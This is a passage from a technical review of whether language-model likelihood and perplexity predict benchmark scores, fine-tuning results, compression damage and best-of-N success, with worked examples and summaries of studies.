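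Another difficulty was that some models had probably been trained on benchmark problems. Huang and colleagues checked for this by looking at the 20% of tokens in each problem to which a model gave the lowest probability. If even these tokens have unusually high probability, the problem was probably in the model's training data. The Qwen models showed this pattern on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, which suggests that their training data included the training problems from both and perhaps the test problems from MATH.

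The team therefore left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics correlation. Including them weakens the correlation from −0.95 to −0.89. The Qwen models score 9 to 15 points above the line through the other models, as one would expect if practice raised their benchmark scores without improving their predictions of new mathematics papers.

Excluding models that don't fit can make any correlation look better, but the team had separate evidence for these exclusions. They kept the DeepSeek-Coder models in the coding results even though these also scored well above the line. They suspected that DeepSeek had used private data similar to the benchmarks, but could not reliably check.

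The format of the questions also made a large difference. Huang and colleagues replaced MMLU's usual lettered options with a *cloze* format, which shows the model only the question and takes the answer it rates most probable as its choice. They did this because developers can train models specifically for multiple choice. With the usual format, the correlation between MMLU scores and bits per character on web pages weakens from −0.89 to −0.66.

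Yi-6B (6 billion parameters) and Llama-1-65B (65 billion) rank differently depending on whether the prompt shows the answer options. Without the options (the cloze format), Llama-1-65B leads by 51.4% to 45.8%, as its better likelihood would suggest. With them (the normal format), Yi-6B leads by 64.0% to 63.6%. Adding the options raises Yi-6B's score by 18 points and Llama-1-65B's by only 12. Some older models do worse with the options than without them.

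### Newer code models

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) repeats the coding comparison with newer models and finds no clear relation between bits per character and average score on the same three Python benchmarks.

They suspected that the scores were misleading. Base models can often solve a problem but write the answer in a form that the test program can't read, or write a placeholder such as "todo" instead of code. On one benchmark, StarCoder2-3B gave 136 answers from which the program could extract no code. Other models had been pretrained on instructions and answers, so they could already answer in the form a benchmark required.

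The remedy was *format annealing*, a short round of extra training on the same 4,995 examples for every model. The examples were public code of the kind the models had already seen, rewritten in the style of the benchmarks. Training stopped once fewer than 1% of a model's answers were empty, or after four passes through the examples. StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell from 136 to 1.

Xuyang and colleagues then tested the models on a wider set of tasks, which included repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several languages. Bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the combined score:

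log(score) = a − b × (bits per character)

Under this formula, equal reductions in bits per character multiply the score by the same factor, so models that already score higher gain more points. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because a score can't exceed 100%.

They argue that the straight line in the 2024 study was one end of this curve. The 2024 data don't show which shape is right. In the coding scores that Huang and colleagues published, the correlation with bits is −0.940 for the logarithm of the score and −0.937 for the score itself. Both shapes rank the models the same way, since the model with fewer bits has the higher score on either one.

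It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from format annealing, because the team also changed the benchmarks and the scale between the first plot and the last. They report that models moved closer to the curve after annealing, including some that had scored too low and some that had scored too high, so the training probably helped. But the relation was weaker for single tasks, especially code repair, and for the database language SQL. It was barely visible on one multilingual benchmark, partly because Qwen models kept writing meaningless text after their answers.

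### Practice for the test

*Contamination* means that a model has trained on the actual test questions. A model can also train on the same kind of task without seeing those questions, for instance on thousands of other multiple-choice exams. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) argues that this second kind of training is legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but makes models hard to compare.

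They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the compute used in pretraining, c is the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

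The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark. The older models improved much more, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on some similar material.

Another experiment suggests that the newer models had learned the format of MMLU rather than its answers. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead in the cloze format, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. On MMLU, the newer models' lead of about 7 points fell to less than one in the cloze format.

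Preparation of this kind weakens the link with likelihood. A few million tokens of exam practice can raise a multiple-choice score by many points, but they are a tiny part of the training data and have little effect on how well a model predicts Wikipedia. Developers give their models different amounts of practice, which can change the ranking in a way that equal practice would not. Each model therefore has its own offset, like the groups in the invented example of six models, and the offsets can be larger than the differences in ability.

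### Giving every model the same training

If unequal preparation hides the relation between likelihood and task scores, the relation should appear when models are prepared equally. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 37 base models and 24 that had been through *instruction tuning*, which is training to follow requests. The 61 models came from six series (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi), and each had at most 14 billion parameters.

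For each of 24 benchmarks, the team fine-tuned every model on that benchmark's training questions, then tested it on the rest. They tried three learning rates per model and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. To measure likelihood, they collected Wikipedia articles, StackExchange questions and summaries of scientific papers, all from 2025. The models were older than these texts, so they could not have been trained on them.

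Fine-tuning the models before both measurements raised the average tau between likelihood and a benchmark score from 0.48 to 0.74. This means the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on both measures rose from about 74% to 87%. When the team averaged likelihood over the three texts and scores over the 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning raised tau from 0.55 to 0.84.

The size of the effect depended on the task. These are the values of tau for likelihood on Wikipedia:

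| Benchmark | Task | Tau without fine-tuning | Tau with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| MRPC | Decide whether two sentences are paraphrases | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| QNLI | Decide whether a sentence answers a question | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation | 0.68 | 0.89 |
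| PIQA | Choose the better way to do an everyday task | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Likelihood was already a good predictor for HellaSwag and PIQA, where choosing an answer is close to predicting ordinary text. It was nearly useless for WiC, MRPC and QNLI, whose formats are rare in ordinary text, so performance depends heavily on whether a model was trained on them. One would expect this pattern if likelihood predicted poorly because models differed in how much they had been trained on the task formats.

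Fine-tuning itself could have created the agreement between likelihood and scores, for example if some models respond better to fine-tuning of any kind. To check, the team compared scores after fine-tuning with likelihood before it. The average tau among base models was 0.78, so a base model's likelihood before fine-tuning is a good guide to how well it will do after fine-tuning for a task.

The study is easier to reconcile with the 2024 result than the difference between 0.55 and −0.93 suggests. Part of the difference comes from the statistic used. The figures Huang and colleagues published give a tau of about 0.80 for their 19 general-purpose models. Huang and colleagues also used only base models, matched the text to the tasks, and put example questions in the prompt for most benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues gave no examples in their main tests. When they prepared the models mildly by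 adding five examples to each prompt, the average tau between pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.61, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.76.

### Limits of the result

Zhang and colleagues had to leave Gemma models out of the likelihood comparison because their software split long documents into windows without adding the special token that Gemma models need at the start of each one. Without it, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-7B scored 18.7 bits per byte on Wikipedia, far worse than the 8 bits per byte of a model that treats all bytes as equally likely. A smaller error of this kind might go unnoticed. The paper's text mentions four excluded models but a table lists eight, so the likelihood results cover either 57 or 53 models.

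The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and their scores after fine-tuning rose with pretraining compute. A single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in these scores, compared with 70% before fine-tuning. Likelihood also improves with compute, so the rankings by likelihood and by fine-tuned score may mainly reflect how much compute each developer used for training.

The paper doesn't report how well likelihood agrees with benchmarks among models of equal size, but its results for pairs of benchmarks put an upper limit on that agreement. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average tau between benchmarks after fine-tuning was only 0.28, so two benchmarks ordered 36% of model pairs differently on average. When two benchmarks order a pair differently, likelihood must disagree with one of them. It therefore disagrees with the average benchmark on at least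 18% of pairs, so its average tau can't exceed 0.64. Across all sizes, likelihood agreed with benchmarks about as well as benchmarks agreed with each other. If that also holds at this size, likelihood's average tau would be only about 0.3.

### Should a test use models as released?

One objection is that most people use a model as its developer released it. If Qwen models do better at mathematics because Alibaba trained them more on it, that training is part of the product, and a ranking that removes its effect would mislead someone who wants help with mathematics today.

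Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their method as measuring a model's potential, and recommend using it alongside ordinary testing. In the blog post *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang writes that ordinary leaderboards show which models work best immediately, while scores after fine-tuning show which adapt best to new data. Companies that plan to fine-tune a model and developers choosing a base model to continue training need the scores after fine-tuning.

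For MMLU, the cloze results are good evidence that newer models had mostly learned the format, but there is no such check for GSM8K. Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as the expected style of answer, so giving every model the same fine-tuning may erase real differences in the skill they had acquired earlier.

The choice of training material can also affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections. Accuracy on a set of 500 problems varied by more than 16% depending on the collection. Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, so testers must choose a substitute. Some companies also make it hard for customers to fine-tune their models.

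Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one solved example. A model first learns the format from that example by reinforcement learning, in which it tries many answers and training favours those that earn a reward. It then practises on the test questions without seeing their solutions, and is rewarded for giving its most common answer. Changing the example changed the results by less than 1%. Accuracy was nearly the same on questions kept out of the practice, which suggests that practising on the test questions gave the model little unfair advantage.

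### What likelihood means after post-training

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through *post-training*. They usually train it on examples of good answers, then on people's preferences between answers, and often on problems whose solutions a program can check. A base model's probabilities estimate what text comes next in documents that people wrote. Post-training changes them to favour the answers the developer wants. The model still assigns a probability to any text, but that probability is no longer mainly an estimate of how common such text is.

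Post-training worsens a model's held-out likelihood on ordinary text even when it makes the model more useful. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction tuning makes a model's output less varied and increases its average loss on text. Both effects were larger in bigger models of one series, but this did not hold across series. Post-training therefore doesn't lower every model's likelihood by the same amount, so a simple correction won't restore the ranking.

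The change can build up over several stages of training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures how far models' samples are from a target distribution, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). It tests OLMo-2, whose developer has released a version from every stage. The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Further training of another model on code did not cause similar harm, so the damage seems to come from instruction tuning in particular.

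Post-trained models are also overconfident. Researchers measure this with *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence in its answers and how often it is right. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), seven Gemma and Qwen base models had calibration errors between 0.02 and 0.07 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while their instruction-tuned versions had errors between 0.33 and 0.66. Accuracy changed by at most three points, rising for three models and falling for four. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found much worse calibration after instruction tuning, although accuracy improved by an average of 3.7%.

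Overconfidence can ruin likelihood without affecting accuracy. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right on 43.6% of the MMLU-Pro questions and the tuned version on 43.1%, but calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.45. Suppose that the tuned model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.88 every time, and divides the rest equally among nine other options. Its average log-likelihood for the correct answer is then

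0.431 × log 0.88 + 0.569 × log(0.12 ÷ 9) = −2.51

A well-calibrated model with the same accuracy, which gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.431, would score −1.93. Guessing at random among ten options would score −2.30, so the tuned model has a worse likelihood than guessing, even though it answers correctly more than four times as often.

These changes probably explain part of another result from Zhang and colleagues. When they used likelihood from before fine-tuning to predict scores after it, tau was 0.78 for base models but 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. They attribute the difference to instruction tuning, which tends to raise benchmark scores while making perplexity worse. The range of sizes may also contribute, because the base models include very small ones from the GPT-2 and Pythia series, while every instruction-tuned model has about half a billion parameters or more. A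 narrower range makes close agreement between the two rankings harder to get.

For a chatbot with a public base version, one could measure the base version's held-out likelihood instead. Huang and colleagues suggest that this might predict the chatbot's scores, and cite an earlier study of Llama models that found such a link for mathematics. However, this measurement doesn't reflect the quality of the post-training, so it can't help anyone choose between two chatbots built on the same base.

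### Reasoning models

The newest kind of post-training teaches models to reason at length before they answer, which makes likelihood harder to interpret. If z is the reasoning that a model writes in response to a question x, the probability of an answer y is

Q(y | x) = Σ Q(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

with a sum over every possible z. This is the same problem as in a latent variable model, because nobody can add up all the possible chains of reasoning. A tester can still compute the likelihood of ordinary text without any reasoning, but that measures the model in a way that people don't normally use it.

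Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with versions that other teams had fine-tuned to reason. The fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points in published scores, though some of that lead may reflect differences in testing, since the scores came from different papers. Most of the lead disappeared after every model went through the same preparation. A model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept its advantage, so it had apparently learned more than the format.

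This suggests that a base model's held-out likelihood might predict the scores of many reasoning models built from it, but Wang and Heckel compared accuracies, not likelihoods. No study from 2026 seems to have tested whether held-out likelihood ranks current frontier models, or reasoning models from different developers, in the same order as their task scores. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study all came out before 2025. Repeating the study with the leading commercial models would be difficult, because their developers generally don't release the base versions or let outsiders compute the probability that a model assigns to a given text.

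## Where likelihood misranks models of the same family

Likelihood predicted translation quality well within each family in Lee and colleagues' study, but the models in every pair differed in size. A harder test is to compare models of equal size, or copies of one model modified in different ways.

### Compressed copies of one model

Developers compress language models to make them cheaper to run. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, *pruning* sets many weights to zero, and *low-rank compression* replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. Afterwards, developers often run a quick check of whether perplexity on Wikipedia text has risen much.

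Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, applied four low-rank methods to Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models and compared perplexity with accuracy on six tests. A higher correlation here means a closer link:

| Test | What the model chooses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | One of four continuations | 0.77 |
| PIQA | One of two ways to do an everyday task | 0.75 |
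| ARC-Easy | One of four answers to a science question | 0.68 |
| ARC-Challenge | One of four answers to a harder science question | 0.62 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two nouns fits a sentence | 0.45 |
| BoolQ | Yes or no | 0.20 |

As in speech recognition, accuracy depends on how the right answer compares with its rivals, while perplexity depends only on the probability of the actual text. Suppose a model and two compressed copies give these log-likelihoods to the two answers to a question:

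| Version | Right answer | Wrong answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −10 | −12 | right |
| Copy 1 | −13 | −15 | right |
| Copy 2 | −11.5 | −11 | wrong |

Copy 1 gives the right answer less probability than copy 2 does, but it still chooses correctly because the wrong answer has become less probable too.

Most of these tests score an option by summing the log-probabilities of all its tokens, but BoolQ compares single tokens. Xu argues that summing over many tokens ties accuracy to perplexity, but this can't be the whole explanation, since lowering every option's sum equally would leave the choice unchanged. Perhaps small errors partly cancel over a long answer, whereas a slight shift towards "yes" can change many BoolQ answers at once. The evidence for either explanation is weak because BoolQ is the only single-token test of the six. On WinoGrande, the problem is instead that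 predicting text fluently helps less, because its creators removed questions that a model could answer from surface word statistics.

A correlation doesn't show how often perplexity picks the wrong model. Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, published scores that make it possible to count. They compressed the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested each version on financial tasks. These are the average scores on five classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and four question sets that mostly require calculations:

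| Version | Compression | Perplexity | Classification | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant | 8-bit | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ | 4-bit | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ | 4-bit | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN | 4-bit | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT | Half the weights removed | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda | Half the weights removed | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

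Perplexity and classification scores rank the six compressed versions identically. On numerical questions, perplexity orders 13 of the 15 pairs correctly, and both errors involve GPTQ. GPTQ trails RTN by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. It trails AWQ by 3.8 points, about four standard errors with more than 5,000 questions. AWQ leads on all four question sets, although one of them accounts for more than half of the average gap.

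Perplexity probably overstated GPTQ's quality because of the text used for compression. GPTQ adjusts a model's weights so that the compressed model behaves like the original on a sample of text. Ye and colleagues took this sample from WikiText, the collection on which they also measured perplexity. AWQ used the same sample, but only to set scaling factors. When the team replaced the sample with financial examples, GPTQ gained 3.0 points on numerical questions and AWQ lost 1.0, which left both at about 60.

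Perplexity alone also doesn't show which ability has suffered. Pruning with Wanda lowered the model's score by 19 points on classification and 41 on numerical questions. Classification only requires the correct label to stay ahead of the others, while a written calculation can fail at any step. The most heavily damaged version reached the 2,048-token limit on about 45% of questions, often repeating itself without giving an answer, compared with fewer than 4% for the original model.

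Perplexity is more reliable as a warning of severe damage. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy for 30 compressed versions of several models, and every version with a perplexity below 22 kept more than 97% of the original model's average accuracy. However, all four tests in that average were multiple choice or yes-or-no, so a loss like GPTQ's on calculations might not have shown up.

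### Quality after fine-tuning

Likelihood tracked task scores more closely after public models received identical fine-tuning, but those models differed greatly in size. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, kept the size fixed. They made 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model by training each on another 100 billion tokens, varying the training objective, learning rate and data mixture. They then fine-tuned every version on commonsense questions, questions with retrieved documents, and questions the model had to answer from memory.

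The 50 versions form 1,225 pairs. This is how often three measures taken before fine-tuning picked the version that did better afterwards:

| Measure | Commonsense | With documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on questions with documents, given five examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Ordinary perplexity did worse than chance, so always choosing the version with the higher perplexity would have been right about two times in three.

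The published scores show the same reversal among versions trained with the same objective, so the mixture of training objectives cannot fully explain it. Some versions learned to fill in missing passages instead of predicting the next token, which hurts ordinary perplexity but can help fine-tuning, and these versions could arguably be counted as a different family. But the team tried five learning rates for each of the seven objectives, and in all seven the highest rate gave worse perplexity and a better commonsense score than the lowest. With prefix language modelling, in which a model reads the start of a text and predicts the rest, perplexity got about 3% worse while the score rose from 70.0 to 73.6.

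Weight decay, a training setting that pulls a network's weights towards zero, can also cause likelihood to misrank models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes three versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. Their held-out losses were 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706 nats, so the third had about 10% higher perplexity than the first. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the second and third versions were both noticeably better than the first. Lower loss tended to go with better results overall, but in three of the study's five groups of models, some models with higher loss did better than others with lower loss.

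Developers also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), this generally reduces held-out loss, but models trained with a constant rate or a moderate reduction often perform as well or better after fine-tuning. Together these studies suggest that some settings lower the loss while making a model harder to adapt. Held-out likelihood is measured before adaptation, so it would not reflect this difficulty.

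*LaBraM at Scale* (2026) reports that longer training can also lower the loss but harm the fine-tuned model, in this case for models of electrical brain recordings. As one model's training loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, its score after fine-tuning dropped from 59.05% to 57.07%. A second model's score fell by about two points, and it did worse on 16 of 23 tasks. These are training losses, so the lower scores might be due to overfitting, which held-out likelihood might have revealed.

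In other comparisons the link is positive but weak. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, trained 96 versions of Llama-3-8B, many of them on text with some words replaced by synonyms or more general terms. They compared each altered version with a matched one trained on repeated original sentences. Improvements in perplexity correlated with improvements in accuracy at 0.38 when a language model chose the replacements and at 0.30 when they came from a dictionary. Some versions improved on one measure and got worse on the other.

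### When the task score is the problem

Likelihood and task quality can disagree even when likelihood isn't the problem. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) compared one ordinary model with 26 federated models, each trained across many clients without moving their data. All 27 models had 16 million parameters. The ordinary model had a test perplexity of 89, and the federated ones ranged from 216 to 384.

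After full fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the ordinary model scored 51.9 and the federated models scored between 50.0 and 53.1. Five networks without pretraining scored between 50.9 and 52.6. Because models scored about the same with or without pretraining, these results are not evidence that perplexity ranked the pretrained models wrongly.

Großer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning scores can mislead and that perplexity measures pretraining more faithfully. They point out that perplexity on GLUE's own text ranked the models almost as test perplexity did, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but this only shows that likelihood on one text predicts likelihood on another. They also say that training only the final layer was the fine-tuning method that best matched perplexity, because its scores had a rank correlation of 0.38 with perplexity. But lower perplexity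 is better, so this positive correlation means that models with worse likelihood tended to score higher.

The pretrained models' scores differed more when there was less data for fine-tuning. With 1% of the usual examples, the ordinary model, which had a far higher likelihood, scored 44.7, and the best of the four federated models scored 40.9. The federated models' scores still didn't follow the order of their perplexities.

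### Predicting task scores as models grow

Training a large model is expensive, so developers try to predict its task scores from smaller ones. One popular formula is

task score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are fitted constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked it on 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. It fitted closely for 18 tasks, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

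| Pattern | What happens as the loss falls | Can likelihood rank the models? |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | The score gets worse | No, the order is reversed |
| Nonmonotonic | The score changes direction | Only over part of the range |
| Noisy | The score follows a trend with a lot of scatter | Only if the models are far apart |
| Trendless | The score shows no clear trend | No |
| Breakthrough | The score stays flat, then rises steeply | Yes, once the rise begins |

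Forecasts made from small models fail on a breakthrough task because the small models' scores don't show when performance will start to rise. But the model with the lower loss can still be the better one throughout the rise, so the 39% is not the share of tasks on which likelihood ranks models correctly.

Some irregular patterns come from how researchers set up the test. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared the 2024 results with those of another team that had used ten of the same tasks. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the 2024 results but followed a clean curve in the other team's, although the 2024 tests used fewer answer options. BoolQ showed a trend in the 2024 results but not in the other team's, because the other team's models covered too narrow a range of losses. The software behind the 2024 results also contained wrong answers for another test, SIQA, which the analysis left out.

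The comparison also depends on which text is used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama dataset beat models trained on C4 web pages when both had the same loss on C4 text. When both had the same loss on computer code, the C4 models did better. This is probably because RedPajama contains more code, so a model trained on C4 has to be better in general to predict code equally well.

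### Translation after pretraining on other languages

In Isik and colleagues' English-to-French experiments, BLEU sometimes fell as cross-entropy improved when they pretrained a model only on English and fine-tuned it on 42 or 210 million tokens of translations. When they fine-tuned on the full 21 billion tokens, pretraining made little difference to BLEU. They measured cross-entropy on the translation task itself, so a poor choice of text for that measurement can't explain why the two metrics disagreed.

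They measured how well the pretraining text suited the task with the score

alignment = pₛ × pₜ + 0.7 pₛ + 0.8 pₜ

where pₛ and pₜ are the shares of the source and target languages in the pretraining text. An even mix of English and French scores 1, French alone 0.8 and English alone 0.7. The first two mixtures caused no trouble for English-to-French translation, but English alone did, and so did German alone and Romanian alone, which both score 0. Low alignment isn't enough to cause the problem, though, since English-to-German translation escaped it even after pretraining on only French or only Romanian.

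Isik and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. BLEU's penalty for short translations never applied in these experiments, so the score fell because fewer words matched the reference translations. COMET scores showed the same pattern, so BLEU's reliance on word matching doesn't explain it either. The pattern also appeared in a smaller model, with 770 million parameters, after English-only pretraining. The cause is unknown, but it may be that cross-entropy scores each word given the correct earlier words, whereas a model that is translating has to continue from the words it has generated.

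Cross-entropy and BLEU agreed on which pretraining text was better, since both were worse with English alone than with the even mix. But cross-entropy did not predict how much English-only pretraining was worthwhile.

### Noise and systematic errors

Some misrankings are just noise. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* reports standard deviations of up to 0.7 across three random seeds, on perplexities of about 20. Two equally good versions of a model could therefore easily differ by a full point.

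Zeng and colleagues divided their pairs of models into five groups by the size of the gap after fine-tuning. The few-shot score on questions with documents picked the better model in about 50% of the closest pairs and about 90% of the most distant. Perplexity became less accurate as the gap grew, so it was most misleading where the choice mattered most. Random error can't explain this, because noise should matter less when one model is clearly better.

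Models with similar likelihoods can also perform very differently after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The team fine-tuned the models and tested them on examples unlike the fine-tuning data. Among models whose pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, the best score was 7.2 times the worst, and the correlation between loss and score was only −0.41.

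Luck during fine-tuning was not the main cause of the differences in task quality. When the team fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, the strong and weak models performed consistently, and only borderline models varied much. The differences also remained when the team matched the models' losses as closely as it could, so measuring the loss more precisely wouldn't have helped rank the models.

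## What can be proved about likelihood, accuracy and repeated sampling

Models with nearly equal losses can perform very differently on tasks, because likelihood puts a useful mathematical limit on task scores only when the likelihood is almost perfect.

A model with zero KL divergence from the data distribution is identical to it, so the model's random samples do exactly as well on any task as the data, on average. If 10% of the worked solutions in the data are wrong, an average of 10% of the model's solutions will be wrong too.

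For a model that is nearly perfect, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality applies. If the task score runs from 0 to 1, then

|model's average score − data's average score| ≤ √(KL ÷ 2)

where KL is the divergence in nats for a whole answer. A model with a KL divergence of 0.02 scores within 0.1 of the data, and one with 0.08 scores within 0.2. These ranges overlap, so the second model can still be the better one. Even 0.02 is very demanding, since it works out at 0.0001 nats per token for a 200-token answer. Once KL reaches 2 nats per answer, the inequality allows any score at all.

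### Two models and a hundred attempts

Many systems now use *best-of-N* sampling, in which a model draws N answers to a question at random and a checker, such as a program that tests code, picks the one with the highest reward. If the model assigns probability p to the right answer, at least one of the N samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The average of this probability over questions is called pass@N.

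Suppose each question has one right answer. Model A gives that answer a probability of 0.1 on 99% of questions and 10⁻³⁰⁰ on the other 1%. Model B gives it a probability of 0.001 on every question.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, in nats | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| Solved with 1 sample | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Solved with 100 samples | 99% | about 10% |
| Solved with 10,000 samples | 99% | almost 100% |

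B has the better likelihood, but A is far more useful with either 1 sample or 100. The 1% of questions where A gives the correct answer a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ add 0.01 × 300 × log 10 = 6.9 nats to its average loss, as much as B's entire loss. These questions lower A's accuracy by only one percentage point, and would lower it by the same amount if the probability were 10⁻³⁰. A probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ is realistic for a long answer, since 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁰.

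B overtakes A after about 4,600 samples, so which model is better depends on how many samples the user can draw. Average loss is a single number that does not reflect this.

### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that does. For a question x and an answer y drawn from the data distribution P, they define the coverage of a model Q at scale N as

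Cov_N = probability that P(y | x) ÷ Q(y | x) ≥ N

Coverage is the share of the data's answers that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower is better despite the name. If P is an answer's probability in the data and Q is its probability under the model, KL divergence is the average of log(P ÷ Q), while coverage is how often that logarithm is at least log N. Coverage therefore counts all answers past that threshold equally, however rare the model makes them.

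Suppose that the data in the example always contain the right answer. At N = 50, coverage is 1% for A and 100% for B, where lower is better. At N = 2,000, it is still 1% for A but falls to zero for B. Coverage therefore correctly favours A for small budgets and B for large ones.

Chen and colleagues prove two results about best-of-N. The first is that if Cov_M is at most ½ and the number of samples N is at least 2M log(1/ε), then best-of-N gets an average reward within Cov_M + ε of what the data's own answers get. For A, with M = 11 and ε = 0.01, 102 samples are enough to guarantee a success rate of 98%, close to the actual 99%.

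The second is that for any model there is some task on which best-of-N falls short of the data's answers by at least half of Cov_2N. Good coverage is therefore necessary for best-of-N only in the worst case, although Chen and colleagues summarise the result as showing that it is necessary. A model with poor coverage can still succeed on a particular task, for instance by reaching the right answers through reasoning that rarely occurs in the data.

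### Why KL divergence is a weak guide to coverage

A low KL divergence does guarantee good coverage. For N of at least 2,

Cov_N ≤ KL ÷ (log N − 1 + 1/N)

In the example, KL equals the average loss because the data have only one answer per question. At N = 100, the bound is 2.5 for A and 1.9 for B. Coverage is a probability, so a bound above 1 gives no information about either model, although A's actual coverage is 1%. For the bound to fall to 1% for A, N would have to be about 10³⁹⁹.

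Combined with the best-of-N result, the bound implies that a number of samples of roughly

N ≈ exp(KL ÷ ε)

is enough to get within ε of the data's success rate. For ε = 0.1 and a KL divergence of 1 nat, that is about 22,000 samples. With 2 nats it is about 485 million. KL here covers the whole answer, so it generally grows with length. A model that is off by 0.01 nats per token reaches 1 nat after 100 tokens and 2 nats after 200, and the formula would have the user draw 22,000 times as many samples for the longer answer.

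No proof could improve the bound much, because Chen and colleagues construct a pair of distributions that nearly reaches it. In their example, the data produce a certain answer with probability p and the model produces it with probability p ÷ N. The same KL divergence can come from a moderate error on many answers or a very large error on a few, and only the first greatly affects best-of-N.

A model can easily make enormous errors on a few answers. Suppose an answer occurs once in 10,000 cases, and a model estimates its probability from 1,000 examples. There is a 90% chance that the examples don't include it. If they don't, and the model just copies the observed frequency, it gives that answer a probability of zero. The model's KL divergence is then infinite, but its coverage is only 0.0001.

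Chen and colleagues found a milder version in Transformers trained to find paths through graphs. They varied the number of intermediate steps from 8 to 24, and about 6% of the training graphs were too hard for the model to learn. KL divergence at the end of training rose in proportion to path length, but coverage stayed about the same.

Likelihood training provably tends to produce good coverage even when KL divergence is large. If a model gives a training example 1/N of its true probability, the model's log-likelihood on that example is log N lower than the true distribution's. A model that does this on many examples will therefore have a lower likelihood than the true distribution, so it can't be the one that maximises likelihood. The resulting bound on coverage doesn't explicitly depend on answer length. Training for likelihood can thus work well for best-of-N even if likelihood is a poor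 way to choose between the resulting models.

### When lower loss means fewer solved problems

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a small Transformer on two conflicting rules. Each graph had four valid paths, but only one counted as correct. In 90% of the graphs a rule based on odd and even numbers determined the correct path, and in the other 10% the opposite rule did. The prompt contained enough information to work out which rule applied, but the calculation was too hard for the model to learn.

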